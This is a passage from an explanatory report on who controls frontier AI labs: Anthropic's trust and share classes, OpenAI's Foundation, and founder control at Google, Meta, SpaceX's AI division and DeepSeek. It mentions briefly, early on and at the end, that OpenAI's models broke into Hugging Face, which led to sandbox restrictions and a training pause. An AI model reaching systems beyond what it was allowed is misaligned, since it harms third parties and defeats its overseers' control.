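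Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for waiting to go public. The New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027, partly because of SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares rose and then fell sharply. The Hugging Face break-in did not become public until July. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

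If the Class N rights stayed as they are, buyers of listed shares would not gain control. The Foundation would still appoint every director, so OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company and be exempt from the stock exchange's rule on independent directors, though the promise to California would still require a majority of directors to be independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would both remain in force after a listing. The Foundation can refuse to give up its Class N rights if new investors demand changes, but nine of the eleven people deciding will also be directors of the company seeking the investment.

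## Who controls Anthropic now?

Seven of Anthropic's founders and a small independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, control the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote decides the other three seats and almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Employees vote on a few matters. The public has been able to buy shares since 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot win a vote that most of the founders oppose.

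Neither Anthropic's trust nor its founders can appoint the whole board alone, so the outcome of a serious dispute between them could depend on one board seat. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director of its business.

### What the trust is for

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough, because that status gives directors no incentive to favour the public. Anthropic wanted its board to include directors chosen by people with no financial stake in the company, especially for decisions whose effects would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

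The trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Like the directors, they must use their powers to see that the company pursues its mission along with profit.

The trustees' main power comes from Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the trust, says the trustees could at first elect one of five directors. They would get a second and then a third as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust's share to four.

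The trust's appointees first held a majority on the board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan. They lost it five weeks later, when Jay Kreps left. His seat was still empty in late October, when 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, listed the directors.

| Director | Background | Who elects the seat now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Founders |
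| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | Founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | | Trust |

The trust was also one person short. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who used to lead the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

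The trustees do not approve individual products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company's leaders, and under the charter in force before the listing they received advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave them time to ask their directors to oppose the action. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would have to work through the board to stop most of them.

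### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of the share prospectus, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Founders, investors and the public | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
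| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| F | A company that seven founders own (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which also decides the other board seats | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The number of votes the Class F share carries depends on how many votes Class A shareholders have. If they have 10 billion, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic sells enough new shares to double the Class A votes, the Class F votes double too. The founders can therefore raise as much money as they like without losing their majority.

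The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, also often called a co-founder, has no part in the vote.

Each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the listing price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven gave away 98%, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still cast more than half the votes.

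### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares on 18 November. The banks handling the sale then exercised an option on extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, according to Anthropic. Those shares were worth $93.5 billion but made up only about 7% of the company, too little to give new investors control under any ordinary set of rules.

The larger change was in who elects the directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the web forum LessWrong, worked out the earlier arrangement from the charter in force in October. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis. Investors with voting preferred stock, a class that usually comes with extra protections, elected Razavi, and the trust controlled the other four seats. Through their new share, the founders now control the three seats that the trust does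 not.

Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The listing therefore moved power from early investors to the founders. The trust kept its four seats, although one now comes with a condition.

### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, but the board can, and four votes would be enough on a full board. The trust elects four directors, but it can fully rely on only three of those seats.

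The fourth is a "designated" seat. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust nominates someone for it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and put the matter to an employee vote. The Class E shares appear to exist partly for such votes. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

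Suppose three of the trust's directors want to replace Amodei, but the designated director supports him. The trust can try to replace that director. If the nominating committee agrees, the new director provides the fourth vote to replace Amodei. If the committee refuses, the employees decide. If they side with the committee, the board stays split four to three in Amodei's favour, and the trust would have to persuade Razavi, the only one of the founders' three directors who is not a founder.

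The committee's membership could therefore matter as much as the employees' opinion. If the trust's directors controlled the committee, it would probably never call a vote.

An empty seat makes the trust's position worse. With six directors, the trust's three could only tie with the other three, so a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail. The October charter lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest, which he surely would over his own job. The trust would therefore have to fill the vacancy before it could dismiss him. If the vacant seat is the designated one, the committee could send even that appointment to the employees.

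Amodei would also remain powerful after being dismissed. The founders could keep him on the board, where he would help supervise his successor, and he would still have one of the seven votes on the Class F share.

Employees can also have power over a company, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when their revolt reversed the dismissal of its chief executive. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic seems to have written this kind of power into its rules. That could make a crisis less likely, because a vote on the designated seat would let the board measure the staff's support before anyone resigned. But the employees would be voting on a director, and losing that vote wouldn't stop them from leaving if the director dismissed a popular chief executive.

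### If the founders wanted a weaker trust

Four founders can win any general shareholder vote, but they cannot elect or remove the trust's directors. Nor can they outnumber those directors by adding seats, because the trust's directors must make up a majority of the authorised board. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees choose the replacement.

Abolishing the trust would be harder still. Under the October charter, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. According to Stokel-Walker, changing the structure adopted for the listing also requires substantial agreement from several parties. Employees are probably among those parties, since Popular AI says the Class E shares carry votes on specified protections.

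Investors have long had another way to remove the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate it. loops found no such rule in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. The rule has apparently survived the listing in some form. 凤凰网 reports that once the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to step down with the board's approval.

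As reported, this vote applies only once the Class F share no longer exists, so the founders cannot use it now. If it did apply today and their 50.1% counted, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes to reach the threshold, and they could block anyone else from reaching it.

It would be easier for the founders to leave the trust in place and outvote it. Their three directors and a friendly designated director would make up four of the seven board members. To keep that director, they need the nominating committee to object to a replacement and the employees to agree with the committee. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

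That is true of a dispute over the deciding seat, but the power is narrow. The employees can apparently only approve or reject the trust's nominee, so the trust could keep nominating people until they accepted one. The trust can also remove the designated director without their approval if it alleges misconduct. The founders cannot use this power to affect the trust's other three directors.

### If outside shareholders wanted more profit

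Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for safety reasons, the share price falls, and investors want directors who will release it. The public Class A shareholders could all vote for such directors and still lose to the Class F share. The prospectus warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

To elect a candidate, investors would need the support of four of the seven founders, or a deadlock among them. When the founders cannot reach a majority, their Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A vote. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, but if one left, the other six could split three to three. If Class A shareholders then favoured an investor's candidate by 60% to 40%, the candidate would win. The founders' own Class A shares would also count in the Class A vote.

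Even then, investors could gain only the three seats outside the trust's control. To change the board's policy, they would still need the support of one of the trust's four directors. Only the trust can replace most of those directors, and its trustees hold no shares that rise in value when a model goes on sale.

The investors could also sue, but they would very probably lose, because the law gives directors a lot of room to balance profit and mission. Their remaining option is to sell their shares. A falling share price hurts employees who own stock and makes the next fundraising more expensive, so directors would notice. But Anthropic has raised so much cash that it can ignore its share price for a while.

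The design therefore protects well against outside shareholders, who could force a change only by persuading insiders. It protects much less against insiders losing their resolve. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote as founders leave. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share, so three people would be enough if five founders remained. If only three remained, two could control the general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

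The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been members for 90 days. The founders may also give it up starting ten years after the listing, in late 2036. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, while the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The trust would then face its first real threat from investors, because they could use the 85% vote against it. That bar is very high, since holders of just over 15% of the votes could save the trust. If the rule counts every share, so could shareholders who did not vote.

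### Why divide control like this?

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board, which nobody could remove, to protect its social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. A critic of that arrangement told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. The Fortune article compares OpenAI's structure before 2025 with Ben & Jerry's and discusses a paper that rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's.

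Anthropic's trustees face more constraints. The company can sue to enforce the terms of the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees behaved recklessly, employees might refuse them the deciding seat, and a very large majority of shareholders could eventually remove them. Limits like these weaken a trust but make investors more willing to fund the company.

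The company defends the founders' share on other grounds, saying it believes the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without such a share, investors who cared only about returns could have bought enough stock to elect three directors, who would have needed only one ally on the board. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth may also make them less eager for profit, though 20% of each holding would still be worth about $4 billion.

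Voting arrangements of this kind have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they badly want to own, so the strongest companies are the ones that can impose them. The difference in returns therefore doesn't show that founder control improves a company.

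### Criticism of the trust

The oldest complaint is about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned early on how much power the trust really has, and some of the documents that would settle the question were still unpublished in October 2026. loops points to two: the agreement that governs the trust and a separate voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors. If it does, the trust could be much less independent than the share classes suggest.

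The prospectus addresses part of this complaint by describing the share classes and explaining how founder control can end. But outsiders still have to trust the company about any term that appears only in a private contract. Anthropic could resolve most of the criticism by publishing both agreements in full, and they seem unlikely to contain competitive secrets.

Critics also object to empty seats on the trust and the board. Two of the first five trustees left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and for a time only three remained. The board seat that Kreps gave up had been vacant for five months when Anthropic filed to go public. By not filling it, the trust left itself without the board majority it had waited years for the right to elect.

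Part of the explanation is that the trust needs people without conflicts of interest. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research institute he ran, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. As AI spreads through business and government, fewer qualified people will be free of such ties. That excuses taking some months to find a trustee. It is a weaker excuse for leaving the directorship vacant, because a director need not meet the trustees' strict standard and the vacancy hurts the trust itself.

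The departure of Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also left a gap in expertise. None of Anthropic's four trustees made their career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise they are meant to have. The trust looks to Mowshowitz like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

When Bernanke joined, Shah partly answered the objection that the trust has no AI specialist. Anthropic quoted him as saying that the trust looks for "expertise, independence, and sound judgment", and that Bernanke had shown all of these in a financial crisis. The trustees' main task is to pick directors, which calls for judgement about people more than about neural networks. Stubbs also advises the US government on the science of national security. But the trustees must be able to tell when a reassuring report from the company is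 wrong. Without a specialist among them, they depend on advice, much of it from the managers they are supposed to check. The trust could fix this by appointing a specialist to its vacant seat.

Others worry about how much depends on the founders, who helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving a handful of people this much power was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt is smaller than it was in 2023 because so few of the first trustees remain, but the founders' hold on the company has become much stronger.

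Another objection is that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't describe a duty to put the mission first, as OpenAI Group's directors must on safety issues. It describes only the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests, and presents the trust as a way to keep that balance responsible. A board with only this duty could release a risky model to make money and claim to have balanced those interests. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

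A director under pressure to release a model would find it easier to refuse if they could point to a rule putting safety first. Anthropic can reply that such a rule helps only if directors apply it honestly, and that most of OpenAI's directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic could still write the rule into its charter for safety decisions and keep the ordinary balance for everything else.

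## How are the other leading labs controlled?

Seven of the nine frontier labs have no foundation or trust that can appoint directors to protect a public mission. At Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and DeepSeek, one or two founders can outvote everyone else. Alibaba's senior managers nominate most of its board. The Chinese state also has powers over all the labs in China.

These labs also affect what OpenAI and Anthropic do, because both companies' safety frameworks allow them to take less careful rivals into account.

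### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried for years to get some legal independence from Google, which bought the London lab in 2014. They wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, and argued that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. The founders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving, since Google owned the lab and paid its bills.

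Google has since tightened its control of DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, one of the lab's founders, stepped down as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He will advise Kavukcuoglu, who oversees the Gemini models, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

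The change was smaller in practice than it looked, because Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023. But Google also told staff that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind to the parent company (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

Pichai therefore chooses the head of AI. A Google DeepMind committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Several other bodies deal with safety. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of AGI, recommends precautions, and works with an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). An AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and some of Alphabet's directors.

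Google describes only one of these bodies, the Launch Review forum, as approving releases. The forum belongs to a division that reports to Pichai, so he could presumably overrule it.

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together elect. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin has 25.3% (Alphabet, 2026). Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so employees can own a lot of the company without having a vote.

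Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone. If Page and Brin disagreed and every share were voted, Brin would need about 52% of the remaining votes to win and Page about 48%. Outside shareholders could decide a vote only if the founders disagreed.

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, a Canadian church pension fund and other investors asked the company to give its audit committee formal oversight of AI. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties the previous October. The board replied that all its directors already oversaw AI with help from a new risk and compliance committee, which met once in 2025.

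The proposal got 3.7% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results. It would still have failed without the founders' Class B shares, with an estimated 11.5%. Those shares did decide the result of a proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31% but would have got an estimated 96% without them. Both estimates assume that every Class B share voted with the board.

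Brin also has influence beyond his votes. He is a director but has no executive title. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, he told hundreds of staff the lab had to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin had used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors with little or no human work. Another said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's role, so this account rests on unnamed sources.

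Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation. He said that outside a public company, his team would have room to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Page and Brin have enough votes to give Google's researchers the same freedom, so Dean's remark suggests that he didn't expect them to do so.

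### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61% of the votes, according to the shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, published by the investor network PRI. He can therefore choose the head of AI and replace any director who objects.

Zuckerberg has used this freedom to change direction quickly. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, 2026). It did not release the model's weights, although Zuckerberg had published an essay in favour of open AI models less than two years earlier.

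A chief executive without voting control could have done much of this with a supportive board. Microsoft, which no founder controls, invested heavily in OpenAI. Zuckerberg's votes matter more when an investment goes badly. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because he was spending heavily on virtual reality, and the other shareholders together could not have removed him.

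In 2025, a shareholder proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to its supporters' count in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). If he holds 61% of the votes and every shareholder takes part, that is about 18% of the total, and the proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had backed it. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that shareholders again voted down every outside proposal in 2026.

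Under the safety framework Meta published in 2025, a leadership team decides whether to release a frontier model and can ask for more tests and safeguards first. Zuckerberg can presumably overrule the team, since its members work for him.

Meta has one independent body with a public purpose, the Oversight Board. A separate trust funds the board, which can order Facebook and Instagram to restore or remove particular posts but has no power over the release of AI models. The board shows that a founder with complete control can give up control over a narrow set of decisions if he wants to.

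### SpaceX's AI division

Elon Musk's xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form that OpenAI's business and Anthropic now have. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

Shareholders can vote to end a company's status as a public benefit corporation, so the status gives little protection when one person controls the company. xAI didn't need any outside body's consent to end its status. OpenAI Group presumably would need the OpenAI Foundation's consent, because it cannot change its mission without the Foundation's agreement.

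xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025 and with SpaceX in early 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the company listed its shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Investors who objected to the plan put his share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the company, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He has a large majority on either figure.

The rules on removing Musk are unusually strict. Only the Class B shareholders can dismiss him as chief executive or chairman or take him off the board, and he controls most of the Class B votes, so he would have to vote against himself, as the investors' letter pointed out. Class B shareholders also elect most of the directors, and Musk can elect the rest as long as he has a majority of all the votes. SpaceX will also use the exemptions open to a controlled company, according to its *S-1/A*, a version of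 its share prospectus.

Musk is also SpaceX's chief technical officer, so he can manage the engineers directly if he wants to. He can release or withhold a Grok model as he chooses, though this is inferred from these powers and not from any published release procedure.

Governments can still constrain Elon Musk. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real women, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it and other countries opened investigations. Within days, xAI restricted Grok's image feature. Regulators could act because the harm was public, but the danger from a model that xAI had not released would not be.

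### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek and co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that was its only source of money until 2026. In April he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to company registry filings reported by Digitimes. A partnership owned the other 66%. Including his share of the partnership, Liang owned 84.3% of DeepSeek, according to Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026), a weaker source than the registry.

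DeepSeek then took outside money for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos had "spooked" the company into raising the money. Investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek directly and had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages (Reuters, *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026). In such a partnership, the investors share in the profits, while the manager normally decides how to vote the shares.

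Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, which The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* calls "a controlling share of the raise". That was only 40% of the round, so the partnership and his earlier shares better explain his control. At the valuation of 351 billion yuan given by Sacra, an investment research site, the whole round bought about 14% of the company, so outsiders own about 8.5%. If all the money bought new shares, Liang still owns about 78%.

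The outside investors also agreed not to sell their shares for five years. The largest was the technology group Tencent, a competitor of Alibaba. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to building AGI. The investors therefore can't easily complain later that he put research ahead of profit.

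Liang's ownership and his position as chief executive apparently let him choose who leads the research and when to publish a model. This inference does not account for any influence the Chinese state may have.

### Alibaba, the start-ups and the Chinese state

Alibaba has thousands of shareholders and no majority owner, but a partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, and if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this rule takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting. The board appoints the group's chief executive, who oversees the Qwen models through the cloud business. Managers therefore have, as a group, much of the protection that founders have at other companies.

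Less is public about Moonshot because it is a private company. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must now disclose their large shareholders. MiniMax's founder has shares with extra votes, while Zhipu has raised money from investment funds owned by Chinese cities. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek may list in Shanghai in 2027.

The Chinese state has formal powers over all these companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore stop a chatbot from launching. The rules do not cover a model that a lab uses only internally, and they address political content much more than catastrophic accidents. A 2017 law also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence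 work.

According to Sacra, the Chinese state also invested in DeepSeek's June round through its national AI fund, which, unlike the other outside investors, is exempt from the five-year ban on selling. The exemption does not by itself give the fund a say over DeepSeek's models.

Informal power is harder to document. In the best-known case, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They cited changes in regulation, but most observers connected the decision to the speech.

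Something similar may have happened to DeepSeek. In July 2026 it told investors that it was suspending its second funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about AI competition between the United States and China spread online (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Officials may have been displeased, or Liang may have been angry that someone had leaked a private conversation. Sacra cites a report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October, so the pause was short.

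The Chinese government could probably make any Chinese lab delay a model, regardless of who owns the lab's shares. It is unclear whether it would do so because a model was dangerous. It might equally press a lab to hurry to catch up with the Americans.

### Does founder control protect caution?

| Lab | One person's control | Outside shareholders' influence | Body bound to a public purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
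| Google DeepMind | None alone; Page and Brin together have 52.7% of Alphabet's votes | Decisive only if the founders disagree | None; its safety councils are internal |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, over 61% of the votes | Cannot outvote him | Oversight Board, for posts only |
| SpaceX's AI division | Musk, about 80% of the votes or more | Cannot remove him | None since xAI dropped its PBC status |
| DeepSeek | Liang, about 78% of the company | Invest through a partnership he manages | None in the company |
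| Alibaba | None; managers nominate most directors | Can reject nominees | None in the company |
| OpenAI | None | Can remove a third of directors a year, but not replace them | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | None alone; seven founders share 50.1% of the general vote | Decisive only if the founders are deadlocked | Long-Term Benefit Trust |

A founder who cannot be outvoted can be cautious even if other shareholders object. Anthropic paused the release of advanced models eleven days after its listing, and its new shareholders had no means of preventing it. This is only a mild test, since there is no sign that they wanted to prevent the pause.

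Brin's conduct at Google is a counterexample. Hassabis had resisted some projects that could have brought in more revenue or improved Google's position in the AI race, according to an earlier Reuters investigation that Cai cites. Google's founders could have used their votes to protect that approach, but Brin pressed the lab to catch up and favoured the kind of research that many people in the field consider the most dangerous. Hassabis had founded DeepMind but sold it, and he had no comparable votes.

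Founder control therefore protects whatever the founder wants, even when that changes. Musk could commit xAI to a public benefit in 2023 and drop the commitment a year later. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat safer against this, because four of its seven founders would have to change their minds together, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

Giving outside shareholders more power might not make the labs more careful. Alphabet's outside investors overwhelmingly wanted equal votes, but few supported the proposal on AI oversight. Some may have thought the existing committees were good enough. Outside investors' views will matter more as the founders leave, because Alphabet's Class B shares become ordinary one-vote shares when their owner sells them. If Page sold all his Class B shares, Brin's share of the votes would rise to about 34%, and the outside shareholders could outvote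 him.

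## Have boards and trusts changed what the labs do?

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee forcing managers into a major safety decision they opposed. Both companies held back models in 2026, but managers announced and defended those decisions as their own. There is limited evidence of gentler influence. Trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model, and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, has testified that the committee formally requested delays.

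A cautious decision is evidence that a board or trust had influence only if managers would otherwise have decided differently. A careful chief executive can hold back a model even at a company with an ordinary board.

### Who approves a release?

At both companies the chief executive normally decides.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone designated in his place, on the advice of senior staff | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 safety policy |
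| Directors with a special role | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board's safety and risk committee |
| Main uncertainty | Whether a release needs the committee's consent in advance | Whether the board has to consider a release at all |

OpenAI has described its committee's role in different ways. The Preparedness Framework lets company leaders approve or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, while the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The later agreement with California calls for "an effective approval right".

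Whether the committee must approve releases or only oversees them matters if it fails to meet, because a model would then be held up only if it needed approval. The answer is presumably in the unpublished contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

Anthropic's prospectus is vaguer. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The company's safety policy requires approval from the board and the trust when the risks posed by rivals are a major reason for going ahead, but that covers only some releases.

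Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. The trust elects both, so people it chose can follow safety decisions closely. It is unclear whether they can stop a release themselves or must persuade the full board. The board could order the chief executive to hold back a model, as any company's board could, if somebody raised the matter in time.

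### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses. On 9 June the company released its first Mythos-class model to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

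The trust is more likely to have influenced this decision than any other. Anthropic says the trust's job includes advising the board and the company's leaders, and the trust's appointees gained a majority on the board that same month, which gave managers a new reason to listen to the trustees. But "encouraged" could mean either that the trustees persuaded reluctant managers to adopt the limits or that they approved of a plan the managers had already made.

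Anthropic's managers would probably have limited the release of Mythos even without the trust. Before the trust existed, the company held back its first Claude model for about six months. A public release of Mythos could also have led to lawsuits and government action if criminals had used it, while a limited release still let the company work with large customers. The trustees may have had more effect on details such as who got access and for how long, but their discussions of those details are not public.

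### Refusing the Department of War

The stand that hurt Anthropic most was against the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei publicly refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The department responded by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work and that officials normally reserve for companies a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March and sued. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investors' guide based on court records and company filings, gives the later dates. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they "constituted unlawful retaliation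 in violation of the First Amendment" and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before acting. In early September a separate designation under another law was still before a federal appeals court in Washington.

Amodei announced the refusal himself, and there is no published evidence that the trust was involved. The trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. Google, which has no comparable trust, agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its technology, but Google and Anthropic also have different leaders and customers, so the contrast is weak evidence that governance made a difference.

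Anthropic's structure may have helped indirectly. Investors elected only one of its directors at the time, so they could not easily have replaced Amodei for putting government revenue at risk, though there is no sign that they wanted to. An ordinary company's directors could also have defended the refusal in court by arguing that it protected the company's reputation and kept engineers from leaving.

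### OpenAI's two pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

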